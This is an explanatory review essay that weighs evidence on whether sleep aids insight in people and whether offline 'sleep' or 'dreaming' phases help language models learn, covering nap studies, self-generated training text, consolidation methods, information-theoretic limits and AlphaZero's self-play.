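Two studies of short naps disagree about which kind of sleep helps. Researchers divide sleep into N1, the drowsy first stage; N2, which is somewhat deeper; N3, or slow-wave sleep; and REM sleep, which has the most vivid dreams. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, gave people the number puzzle and then had them rest in a dark room for 20 minutes, holding an object that would wake them if they dropped it. Those who drifted into N1 but no deeper spent about a minute there on average, and they found the shortcut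 far more often than those who stayed awake. Those who reached N2 found it least often.

Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, used the nap procedure with a different puzzle. Their participants sorted clouds of moving dots by direction, which was often hard to see. Shortly before the nap, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the answer, but nobody told the participants. The researchers had registered a prediction that N1 would help and N2 would not. Instead, the N2 group did best, and the N1 group did not do significantly better than the waking group.

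In a closer repeat of the 2004 experiment, four people found the number shortcut after a quiet night and nobody did after staying awake (*Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, 2023). The difference was in the expected direction but could easily have been chance (p = 0.09, even on a one-sided test). Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, instead used a riddle in which Zoe throws a stone and it lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the court is called the sky. Sleep didn't improve the chance of solving it. The table gives the share of people who found the answer in each study.

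| Study | Problem | After sleep | After a waking break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Number shortcut | 59% | 23% |
| Lacaux and colleagues | Number shortcut | 83% (N1 only), 14% (N2) | 31% |
| Löwe and colleagues | Dot colours | 64% (N1 only), 86% (N2) | 56% |
| *Overnight exposure to pink noise* | Number shortcut | 18% | 0% |
| Bieth and colleagues | Riddle | 5% (no REM), 11% (REM) | 20% |

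The two nap studies disagree most sharply over N2, with success rates of 14 percent in one and 86 percent in the other. The difference may be due to the different puzzles they used. But both teams grouped participants by how they happened to sleep, rather than assigning them to a stage of sleep, and people who doze lightly may differ in other ways from people who stay alert or fall asleep quickly. Lacaux and colleagues have some evidence against this concern. They excluded from the comparison 16 people who had found the shortcut before the break, and only three of those people went on to sleep in N1 without going deeper.

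There is even less evidence that sleep helps with problems that have no repeated pattern to extract. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (2018), Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues asked 77 people to solve matchstick and coin puzzles and to explain how magic tricks worked. Neither three hours of sleep nor an equally long waking break raised the solution rate. Steffen Gais, one of the researchers, had also worked on the 2004 experiment.

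### Rest without sleep

A waking break can help as much as sleep, at least with the number puzzle. Craig, Ottaway and Dewar (2018), in *Rest on it*, found that people were more than twice as likely to discover the shortcut after ten minutes of quiet rest as after ten minutes of an unrelated perceptual task. Lacaux and colleagues point out that people resting quietly may slip briefly into N1 sleep, which the study didn't check. If they did stay awake, the result counts against the claim that insight needs sleep, but it is still fairly good evidence for offline processing, which can also happen while awake.

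It is uncertain whether mind wandering helps people solve problems creatively. *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012) found that an easy task during a break helped creative problem solving more than rest did, supposedly because it let the mind wander. In 2024, Murray and colleagues found no such benefit in two studies with 443 people.

After their nap, Lacaux and colleagues' participants needed another 94 puzzles on average to find the answer. Löwe and colleagues argue that if replay had joined the right memories during the nap, people should have known the answer at once. They suggest that sleep might instead weaken connections throughout the brain, so that people rely less on the method they learned first. According to the related overfitted brain hypothesis, dreams stop the brain from fitting its daily experience too closely.

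Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that Kim and colleagues used against overfitting, is a rough machine learning equivalent of weakened connections. It works during ordinary training, without a separate phase. If sleep helps insight by weakening connections, developers may already have the benefit.

Better evidence for replay comes from experiments in which researchers choose at random which problems a sleeper revisits. In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) gave each puzzle its own soundtrack and played half of the soundtracks to 20 sleepers, most of whom often had dreams in which they knew they were dreaming. The next morning, the participants solved 30 percent of the puzzles whose soundtracks had played and 22 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.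 They solved 42 percent of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17 percent of the rest, but people may be more likely to dream about puzzles they are already close to solving.

Sanders and colleagues, whose puzzles Konkoly and colleagues later used, played the sounds during slow-wave sleep instead. This raised the next day's success rate from 21 to 32 percent. In this earlier study, the sounds were the only difference between the two sets of puzzles, so returning to a problem during sleep probably can help. But the researchers chose which problems to prompt, and an artificial system without such prompts would also have to work out which memories to revisit.

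Bieth and colleagues looked for recombination directly by asking participants, before and after the break, to rate how closely pairs of words connected with the riddle were related. Compared with people who had stayed awake, those who had REM sleep tended to rate distant concepts as closer after the break than before it. They didn't solve the riddle more often, but only ten people in the whole study solved it after the break, too few to show whether the new associations helped.

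### Dreams as practice for perception

Dreams might be useful even if they rarely solve problems. In *Learning beyond sensations* (2023), Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues propose that dreams help the brain learn to recognise things, such as a cat seen from an unusual angle. In their account of "adversarial dreaming", feedback pathways run from higher brain areas towards the senses and generate dreams. Feedforward pathways run the other way and classify the activity they receive as coming from the outside world or not.

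In the model, the hippocampus stores summaries of what the system sees while awake. During REM sleep it retrieves two of them, and the feedback pathways turn the mixture, plus some random activity, into a new experience. The two pathways then compete over the quantity

L = −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real sensation, z is the mixture of memories, and G(z) is the dream made from it. D is the probability that the feedforward pathway assigns to an experience being real. That pathway learns to make L smaller, and the feedback pathway learns to make it larger. If D is 0.9 for a real sensation and 0.2 for a dream, L is about 0.33. Once dreams are so realistic that D is 0.5 for both, L is about 1.39. To keep telling dreams from real sensations, the feedforward pathway has to learn what real objects are like.

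When the researchers removed REM sleep from the model, its internal activity became a much poorer guide to what kind of object it had been shown. They also describe "contrastive dreaming", in which the brain generates several versions of one experience, perhaps with part of an object hidden, and learns to represent them alike.

The evidence that this improves learning comes from a computer model, and nobody has shown that brains work this way. The two methods also come from machine learning, where engineers already use them in ordinary training, so citing the proposal as independent biological evidence that machines need to dream would be circular. The proposal does explain exactly how an invented experience could teach a system something, which most comparisons with sleep leave out.

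### From brains to machines

Animals may sleep for reasons that don't apply to software. Löwe and colleagues mention that weakening connections during sleep may help keep the brain's energy needs stable and limit interference between memories. But a computer chip uses about the same energy to multiply by a large weight as by a small one. Perhaps animals have to rest anyway, and the brain then does work it could have done at another time. The waking replay in rats fits this possibility.

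Animals also have to learn from far less material. Deperrois and colleagues note that animals don't need millions of labelled examples to recognise objects. An animal that meets a predator once has good reason to replay the encounter many times, whereas a language model may read thousands of descriptions of similar encounters. But this difference is shrinking as developers run short of new human text.

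The most important difference between a brain and a model is that developers can copy and retrain a model, keep its training text, and restore saved weights if an update goes wrong. A brain has no such archive and can revisit past experiences only by regenerating them from memory, so replay may solve a problem that developers don't have.

Defenders of the comparison reply that interference is a computational problem, which affects any system that stores many things in the same connections. Their view has historical support, because McClelland and colleagues based their theory of the brain partly on the failures of artificial networks. A more recent experiment, *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, used simulated neurons that exchange brief pulses, as brain cells do. After the network learned a second task, its accuracy on the first fell to 52 percent, no better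 than chance, but a sleep phase prevented this loss.

Interleaving the two tasks in ordinary training had the same effect. The reply is therefore convincing about the problem but doesn't establish that sleep is the solution. It also concerns only consolidation. A system could avoid interference perfectly and never have a new idea, so the case for recombination needs other evidence. The human studies of insight are too inconsistent to support it.

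Interleaving old text with new can take little extra computation if the developer has kept the old text. For example, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens might have to learn a million new ones each day. Retraining it on everything would take about 10 million times as much computation as training on the new text alone, but mixing in one old token for each new one would take only twice as much. It is uncertain whether such a small sample would protect everything the model knows, but the developer could use a larger one if it didn't.

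Replay from memory becomes more attractive when the original training data is no longer available. For example, a hospital might train an AI assistant on patient records that it later has to delete. The hospital couldn't mix those records back in when training the model on new cases, so the model would have to generate its own practice material from what it had retained, much as a brain does.

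## Experiments that give language models a sleep phase

Several groups have built language models that process information offline, so the case for a sleep phase no longer depends only on comparisons with animals. The designs differ most in where the model keeps the results. In *Sleep-time Compute*, the model writes notes. Lee and colleagues store the results in a temporary block of numbers, while Behrouz and colleagues add lasting parameters to the model.

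### Notes prepared between requests

An AI assistant often has its material, such as a programmer's code, long before anyone asks about it, but it normally starts reasoning only when a question arrives. Lin and colleagues have the model use the idle time to rewrite the material, adding inferences that might be useful later. The model then reads the new version instead of the original when answering questions, and needs less reasoning to do so.

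To test this, the researchers split existing mathematics problems in two, so that the model saw the facts first and the question later. For example, the facts might be that a bakery sells 40 loaves each weekday, twice as many on Saturday and none on Sunday. Before seeing the question, the model can work out that the bakery sells 280 loaves a week. That leaves only one multiplication if the question is how many loaves it sells in four weeks, but the weekly total does not help if the question is how many more it sells on Saturday than on Friday.

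Models with notes matched the accuracy of models without them while using about a fifth as many tokens to answer school word problems and questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With the same number of answering tokens, they also did better than a method in which the model makes several quick attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct one. This is a demanding comparison because users rarely have a perfect checker.

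The benefit was small for OpenAI's o1 model. On the word problems, models that could reason at length did slightly better without notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. Results were similar in a test where programming agents had to work out which files a new feature would change. Agents that had explored the code beforehand needed up to a third fewer tokens when the budget was small, but with a large budget, agents without this preparation did better.

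These savings don't count the tokens the model uses to write its notes. In a separate calculation that includes them, Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting, because fast answers need more expensive computing. With ten questions about the same material, the average cost per question fell by up to a factor of 2.5.

This depends heavily on the price difference, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that an answer takes 1,000 tokens without notes and 200 with them, and that writing the notes takes 20,000. If a token costs one unit when the model is idle and ten when it is answering, each answer costs 10,000 units without notes. With notes, each answer costs 2,000 units plus its share of the 20,000 spent on writing them, which comes to 22,000 for a single question but only 4,000 each for ten. The notes save money from the third question onward.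 With ten questions, the offline phase saves money and waiting time but uses more than twice as much compute, at 22,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

Lin and colleagues also found that notes improved accuracy more when the questions were more predictable. They measured predictability as the probability another language model assigned to each question, given the facts, and sorted the questions into five groups. Gwern's daydreaming loop is meant to find connections that nobody would expect, so these results give it little support.

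At a developer conference on 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which also tidies notes between sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, agents add to their notes piecemeal as they work, so duplicates and contradictions build up. Reviewing many sessions together can also reveal patterns that no single agent could see, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. Customers pay the normal price per token for dreaming, without the idle-time discount that Lin and colleagues assumed.

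The public evidence that the feature works is thin. In its launch post, Anthropic reports that the legal AI company Harvey saw its agents' completion rates rise about sixfold in tests, so the agents had previously finished at most about 17 percent of their tasks. Anthropic links the improvement to agents remembering things like workarounds for particular file types, which plain notes might also have preserved. To measure what dreaming added, Harvey would need to compare agents using reorganised notes with agents using the same notes unchanged.

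### Repeated passes over a full context window

Notes are still text, which the model has to read again for every question. Lee and colleagues instead have the model store what it has read in fast weights, a grid of numbers whose size doesn't grow with the text. In the simplest version, each token changes the grid, S, according to

S_new = αS_old + βvkᵀ

Here k is a list of numbers used as a label, v is the information to store under it, and vkᵀ is the grid made by multiplying every number in v by every number in k. The model sets α, which controls how much of the old memory to keep, and β, which controls how strongly to write the new entry. It looks up information by multiplying S by a label.

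For example, let α and β both be 1, and start with an empty grid. If the model stores (3, 5) under the label (1, 0), looking up (1, 0) returns (3, 5). Storing something else under (0, 1) doesn't change this result. But if the model stores (2, 7) under (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the original label, looking up (1, 0) returns (4.2, 9.2). A grid of fixed size therefore mixes together memories that have similar labels. The model in the experiments adds a correction to this update rule.

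Lee and colleagues' model makes N passes over each piece of text before it clears its context window, while other models with fast weights make only one. On each pass after the first, it feeds its layers' output back into the same layers and updates the fast weights again. It keeps only the fast weights from the sleep, and later answers in a single pass.

During training, the researchers adjust the model's ordinary weights so that it answers correctly after sleep. The model therefore learns what to store and how to use the extra passes to prepare it.

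The first experiment used Rule 110, a simple procedure for changing a row of zeros and ones, to separate reasoning from memory. At each step, a digit becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. For example, 00110 becomes 01110 and then 11010. Nobody knows a general shortcut that avoids working through the steps in order. The model read four rows of 24 digits, clearing its context window after each one, and then had to give each row's first digit after a set number of steps. More steps require more reasoning, but the model still has only four rows to remember.

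With 32 steps, a model that made one pass got all four digits right about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing, even after nearly 5 billion tokens of training. Two passes raised the score to about 20 percent, and three or four raised it above 30 percent. The model was still far from mastering the rule. If its four answers were independent, a score of 30 percent would mean that it got each digit right about 74 percent of the time.

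A task called Depo comes closer to what supporters want from an offline phase, because the model has to connect facts it read at different times. It reads up to 75 links, such as "b leads to a", in random order across four context windows. Only after it sleeps is the model given a starting point and a number of links to follow, from one to sixteen, and it has to say where they lead. With one pass, the model made little progress on chains of four or more links. With two, it stalled on chains of eight. Only the model with four passes had begun to improve on chains of sixteen by the end of training.

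This is good evidence that offline passes can organise separate facts for questions nobody has asked yet. However, all the facts came from a single text of about 300 tokens, and the model had been trained on millions of tokens of the same kind of puzzle. This is a much easier setting than a year of conversations, where the useful links could be of any kind.

Lee and colleagues also used GSM-Infinite, a collection of computer-generated word problems padded with distracting sentences, to test two models that other developers had pretrained. Both models did better with longer sleep, especially on problems with more arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved.

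| Model | Passes | Six operations | Eight operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) | 1 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
| Ouro | 4 | 61.5 | 27.2 |
| Jet-Nemotron (2 billion parameters) | 1 | 74.2 | 35.1 |
| Jet-Nemotron | 6 | 81.2 | 38.8 |

Ouro may have gained more because it had already learned to run its layers repeatedly during pretraining. The researchers repeated the Ouro experiment with three random seeds and compared the models after 815 training steps. The average score on problems with six operations rose from 28 percent with one pass to 53 percent with four, so the improvement didn't depend on a single run.

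In this test, though, the question came before the rest of the problem. The model already had the question when it began its extra passes, so they were closer to reasoning about a request than to offline processing. The researchers also required an immediate answer, without written intermediate steps. An ordinary model that could write out the arithmetic might not need the extra passes.

### Whether more training would do the same

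Lee and colleagues claim only that models without extra passes fail these tasks under a fixed training budget. Their evidence is therefore about how efficiently a model learns from a given amount of text, and it doesn't show that there is any ability scaling could never produce.

The models in each comparison trained on the same text but used different amounts of compute. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, so a model with four passes uses about four times as much as a model with one. Jet-Nemotron repeats only the middle half of its layers, so its six passes use about 3.5 times as much compute as one. The researchers did give the single-pass models one advantage by tuning the learning rate on them and using the same rate for all the others.

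An obvious control would be to train a single-pass model on four times as many examples. This would be easy for Rule 110, since a computer can generate unlimited rows and the original experiments took less than a day on one graphics card. Lee and colleagues defend the fixed text budget because text that requires a lot of reasoning is rare, even on the web. That is a good reason to care about learning from limited text, but in these tests text was unlimited and the real constraint was compute.

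Another control would be a deeper model with sixteen different layers. The Rule 110 model has four layers, so running it for four passes takes about the same compute per token. Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made this kind of comparison for models that repeat layers during ordinary text prediction. On a scale where 1 would mean that repeated layers work as well as the same number of different ones, they estimated the value of a repetition at 0.46, so repeating layers was worse than adding new ones at about equal compute.

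That result doesn't settle the question for sleep. Repeated layers need less storage than new ones, and with sleep the model makes its extra passes before it has to answer, whereas a sixteen-layer model would be slower for every word it writes. The choice may depend on how often people use the model after it has read something. Slow reading and fast answers make sense if a firm's assistant reads a contract once and then answers 500 questions about it, but a developer would waste money on preparation if nobody ever asked about most of the documents.

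### Training text that a model writes for itself

Fast weights disappear at the end of a sequence, so they cannot give a model lasting knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues' dreaming method instead changes the model's ordinary parameters. It builds on SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues developed in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) to help models learn from new passages.

A model learns surprisingly little from training directly on a new passage. SEAL first has the model write its own study material from the passage, then rewards it when training on that material improves its performance.

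1. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of its implications.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains on what the list contains.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.
4. The original model trains to write more lists like the one whose copy scored best.

Suppose the model reads a passage about a family that ran a lighthouse from its opening in 1874 until 1931. It might write that the lighthouse was open in 1900, that the family ran it for 57 years, and that a family member was in charge in 1920. These sentences add no information, but they restate the passage in forms that later questions might use.

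Zweiger and colleagues tested the method with a model of 7 billion parameters, 200 Wikipedia-style passages and 974 questions. The model answered 32.7 percent correctly before training and 32.2 percent after training on the passages alone. Training on implications it had written raised the score to 41.0 percent, before it had received any rewards for writing useful ones. After two rounds of rewards, it reached 43.8 percent. So about three quarters of the improvement came from training on the model's original implications, and the rest came from learning to write better ones.

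Computing the rewards is slow because each list requires training and testing a copy of the model. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds of 50 passages each, with five lists per passage, take four to six hours if the tests run one after another. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem usually needs a fraction of a second.

SEAL also depends on questions with known answers, which in these experiments came with the passages. A company's internal reports wouldn't include any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it has the passage in front of it, but a misreading would affect both the study material and the test. SEAL doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting either. When the researchers trained a model on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell.

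### Consolidating before dreaming

Behrouz and colleagues try to prevent this forgetting by protecting the model's new knowledge before dreaming begins. Their model contains several blocks of parameters that change at different speeds. One might update every 1,000 tokens, another every 5,000 and another every 10,000. The fast blocks learn quickly but also quickly overwrite what they have learned, so the model has to move knowledge out of a fast block before that block's next update, which it does in three steps.

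1. The model calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It makes a second version of itself, with the fast block already updated and a small set of new parameters in the next slower block. It trains only these new parameters, until the second version behaves like the first.
3. It applies the update, switches on the new parameters, and clears the fast block's temporary ones for reuse.

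The second version no longer has the information stored in the fast block, so it can match the first only if the new parameters store that information instead. The older parameters stay frozen, so this training cannot damage them. Developers often use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, to transfer knowledge from a large model to a small one, but here the larger version learns from the smaller one.

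The training reduces the quantity

L = (1 − λ)F(teacher's text) + λF(student's text)

The teacher is the old version of the model and the student is the new one. F measures how much their predictions differ on a piece of text, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to text the student generates. Including this text matters because a small mistake can lead the student into sentences the teacher would never have generated, which the student must also learn to continue from.

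Behrouz and colleagues found that the student could absorb the teacher's knowledge without learning to use it well. They therefore added a reward for completing texts as the teacher did, scored partly on meaning and partly on exact wording. A 10-word completion that differs from the teacher's in 2 words scores 0.8 for wording.

After this consolidation, the model writes "dreams" to train on, following the SEAL procedure with two changes. First, while writing, it also activates a randomly chosen, unrelated part of its network, which is meant to produce new combinations. Second, it estimates how useful each dream will be from how strongly it would change the weights, and tests mainly the most promising ones. In an experiment with visual puzzles, the model wrote 60 dreams for each puzzle and discarded 45 without training on them. As in SEAL, a dream earns a reward if a copy of the model does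 better after training on it.

### Tests of continual learning

In one set of tests, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to sort text into up to 150 categories, which were introduced in stages. The model with consolidation was more accurate than the alternatives on all three text datasets, including a standard method that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks.

In another test, the model learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages it had not seen in pretraining. A model that relied only on its context window did well with one language but lost most of the benefit when it learned both in sequence. With three stages of consolidation, the model translated almost as well after learning both languages as after learning each one separately. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of at least one language.

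The consolidation phase also helped a small model find and combine facts scattered through texts of up to 10 million tokens, although the model first had to be fine-tuned for that task. Two competing designs became much less accurate beyond about 1 million tokens.

These are some of the best results for a sleep phase that leaves lasting changes. But none of the competing methods in the category and translation tests mixed old examples into the new training, which is the easiest remedy for forgetting when the old material is still available. It is also unclear how long the method could continue, because the researchers build spare parameters into the model from the start and switch them on gradually. A model that kept learning for years would presumably run out of them.

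Behrouz and colleagues then repeated the test with 200 passages to see what each part of sleep contributed. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly in this experiment and in Zweiger and colleagues' original one.

| Training | Zweiger and colleagues | Behrouz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without self-written text | 32.2 | 32.0 |
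| Self-written text, no rewards | 41.0 | not tested |
| SEAL | 43.8 | 43.2 |
| Consolidation without dreaming | not tested | 36.2 |
| Consolidation and dreaming | not tested | 46.2 |

Without dreaming, the score falls by 10 points, or about 97 of the 974 questions, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. Consolidation alone beats ordinary fine-tuning by about 4 points. But the complete system beats SEAL by only 3 points, or about 29 questions, so most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from a method that already worked without a separate consolidation phase. The results for the visual puzzles are similar. The complete system succeeded in 80 percent of attempts and SEAL in 72.5 percent, but each had only 40 attempts, so the difference is three successes.

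The best score in the table is less than half. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could easily understand them when they were in its prompt, so an assistant that could look up the right passage would probably do much better than one trained on all 200 during a sleep phase. Storing the facts in the weights is more useful when the assistant can't tell which passage to look up, or when the answer depends on many passages at once, but this test covers neither case.

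### The missing equal-compute comparison

In each of these projects, the researchers kept something equal between the models that slept and the models that didn't, but none of them kept total compute equal in their main comparisons.

| Design | What stayed equal | Extra work for sleep | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleep-time Compute* | Tokens used while answering | Writing the notes | Leading commercial models of early 2025 |
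| Lee and colleagues | Training text | Up to about four times the training compute | 2 billion parameters |
| Behrouz and colleagues | New material to learn | Distillation, and writing and testing dreams | 8 billion parameters |

Behrouz and colleagues briefly compared training times on competition mathematics. For the same number of training steps, ordinary fine-tuning took a quarter as long as their sleep method. But when they trained both to the same scores on three tests, fine-tuning took between 3.6 and 4.8 times as long. This is a point in favour of sleep, since developers care more about how long it takes to reach a result than how many steps it takes.

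However, fine-tuning was a weak baseline. In the main experiment, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter model worse on two of the three tests. Reinforcement learning and ordinary self-distillation both did better, but the comparison of training times leaves them out. In ordinary self-distillation, a model learns from its own answers without the other parts of the sleep procedure. On the 2024 AIME questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.8 percent before any of this training, 76.6 percent after self-distillation, 77.9 percent after self-distillation with extra parameters, and 79.2 percent after the full consolidation phase. There are only 30 questions, so the last improvement is less than half a question, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

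These experiments cannot show whether a developer should spend compute on a sleep phase unless the models being compared use equal amounts of it. If a model with a sleep phase beats an ordinary one after using four times as much compute, the ordinary model might have done as well with the same amount.

The results may also change with model size. Lin and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of early 2025, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but newer models have surpassed them. The method they tested did not change the models' weights. Methods that do change weights have worked only in much smaller models. Kimi K3, the large open model, has at least 300 times as many parameters as the largest model that Behrouz and colleagues used.

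A larger model might benefit less from extra passes, because it already has many more layers in which to work through a problem. It might benefit more from dreaming, because it can draw better implications from what it reads. But each dream would take more computation to test, since testing involves training and questioning a copy of the whole model. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a test that takes 40 seconds with SEAL's 7-billion-parameter model would take more than three hours on the same hardware with a model 300 times as large. A developer could use a small model to write and test dreams for a large one, but would then need to check that text which helps the small model also teaches the large one something new.

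## Whether generated experience can teach a system something new

Zweiger and colleagues' model answered more questions correctly after training on implications it had written itself, although these added no information to the passages they came from. A theorem from information theory seems to rule out this kind of gain. If it does, a sleep phase could reorganize what a system knows but not add to it.

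### The data processing inequality

Suppose that X is a fact about the world, Y is the data a system has collected, and Z is anything the system computes from Y alone. The data processing inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

For example, let X be whether a ferry is running today. The odds are even, so there is one bit of uncertainty. Let Y be a message about the ferry from a friend who is right 90 percent of the time. The message leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits about the ferry. A model could rewrite the message as a hundred news reports, but together they would carry at most 0.53 bits about the ferry. A second model that treated the reports as independent would become almost certain, and it would be wrong one time in ten.

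The inequality holds for every computation, including one with random steps, as long as the randomness is independent of X, so it covers replay, dreams and self-written text. By thought alone, a system can't learn more about whether the ferry is running, or how a new drug affects the liver, than its data already indicate. If the system phones the harbour, the inequality no longer applies, because Z no longer comes from Y alone.

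Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a similar limit applies to the length of the shortest program that could produce some data. Taken at face value, both results imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing itself, since the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short.

### What a learner has not yet worked out

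Under the inequality, a consequence counts as known as soon as the data determine it, however much work it would take to find. Tic-tac-toe illustrates the difference between what the data determine and what a learner has seen. The game has 5,478 legal positions, including the empty board. A game lasts at most nine moves, so a learner that has watched ten games has seen at most 91 positions, less than 2 percent of the total.

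If the learner also has the rules, it can compute the value of every position, meaning the result if both sides play perfectly. It works backwards from the 958 finished positions, whose results follow from the rules. In any other position, the player to move chooses the move that leads to the best value for that player. Suppose two squares are empty and it is O's turn. If O takes the first square, X completes a line with the second and wins. If O takes the second square, X fills the first and nobody wins. O therefore takes the second square, and the position's value is a draw. A computer can repeat this for all 4,520 unfinished positions in a fraction of a second, and the value of the empty board is also a draw.

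The rules fixed these values from the start, so the calculation doesn't violate the inequality. But the learner couldn't tell which moves lose until it did the calculation, and it can now avoid losing any future game.

The ten games contributed nothing to the calculation, but they do show how particular people play, which cannot be derived from the rules. If one opponent always opens in a corner, no amount of calculation from the rules will reveal it.

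Chess has too many positions for a program to work backwards through all of them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number at 10⁴⁷. A computer that evaluated a billion positions per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to get through them. A program therefore has to find and store patterns that hold across positions it will never examine.

### Information for a learner with limited compute

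Finzi and colleagues turn this reply into mathematics. Their learner has to describe some data X with a program P that runs within a time limit T. It chooses the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second term time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure this learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

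Both quantities depend on the time limit, which means that computation can increase them. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can tell from a random one. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the time-bounded entropy rises by more than

n − k − nε − c

where ε is the tiny advantage a fast program might have in spotting the difference, and c is a constant. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million, a learner with unlimited compute faces at most 256 bits of uncertainty, while a fast one faces almost a million.

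The theorem answers the objection in principle, provided that such generators exist, which cryptographers generally assume but nobody has proved. It supports the case for dreaming much less, because all the added bits look like noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output has almost no epiplexity. Their weaker theorem about structure shows that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but it doesn't identify any. The claim that computation can create useful lessons therefore depends on experiments.

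In one of these, the researchers trained models to predict the result of running three cellular automata for 48 steps. Cellular automata are procedures like Rule 110, which Lee and colleagues used to test their sleeping model. All three take the same amount of computation to run and have almost identical programs. The models mastered Rule 15 quickly because its patterns repeat, and they made no progress on Rule 30, whose output looks random. On Rule 54, which produces predictable structure and some randomness, their loss kept falling as they trained with more compute. To estimate epiplexity, the researchers trained a student model on data generated by a teacher model while the teacher was itself learning, and added up how far their predictions differed at each step. Repetitive data score low because the student soon catches up, and random data score low because the teacher has learned nothing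 to pass on. A system that generates its own training material could use the same amount of computation to produce any of these three kinds of data.

Rearranging existing data can also change what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. The first gave the list of moves before the final board position. The second gave the final position first, so a model had to work out how the game might have reached it, which made the data harder to predict. After some further training, the models that had learned from the second format were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and about as good at chess puzzles. This small experiment directly shows that reorganising old experience can help with a new task, although Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee this for any particular task.

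*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure as a reward. One model writes training data for another, and gets a larger reward when a new batch lowers the second model's loss on the data written so far. This should discourage both trivial text and noise. But the reward favors learnable material whether or not it is true, so a detailed, consistent description of a fictional country could score very well.

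### AlphaZero's practice against itself

AlphaZero avoids this problem because the rules of the game decide who has won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training, which started from a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats four steps.

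1. Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations, guided by p and v. How often it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. It picks a move according to π and does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
4. The training adjusts the weights, θ, and the new network plays the next games.

The adjustment in the last step reduces

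(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the network rated a position at 0.4 and then lost, this term is 1.96, whereas a forecast of −0.5 would have made it 0.25. The second term is smallest when p matches π, and the third penalizes large weights.

The simulations look ahead, so π is usually a better guide than p. The network learns to choose, without any simulations, moves that previously took 800 simulations to find, and the next simulations start from this better network. If the network overrates some kind of position, it will lose games from such positions, and training on the results will correct the error.

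The table shows how long each version trained and how it did in a 100-game match against a leading program.

| Game | Opponent | Training games | Training time | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after 3 days' training) | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 | 0 | 40 |

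AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining far fewer positions per second, 80,000 compared with 70 million. It also discovered the 12 openings that people play most often. Even if each of its training games had lasted 200 moves, its training would have covered fewer than 10 billion of the about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, so it had to play well in positions it had never seen.

AlphaZero is the clearest evidence that a system can learn a great deal from experience it generates itself. It is also a success for scale in the loose sense, since Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. But AlphaZero was given the complete rules, which it used both to simulate moves and to score games. A nurse planning a night shift has no such rules for how patients will respond.

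### Dreamer's practice in a learned world

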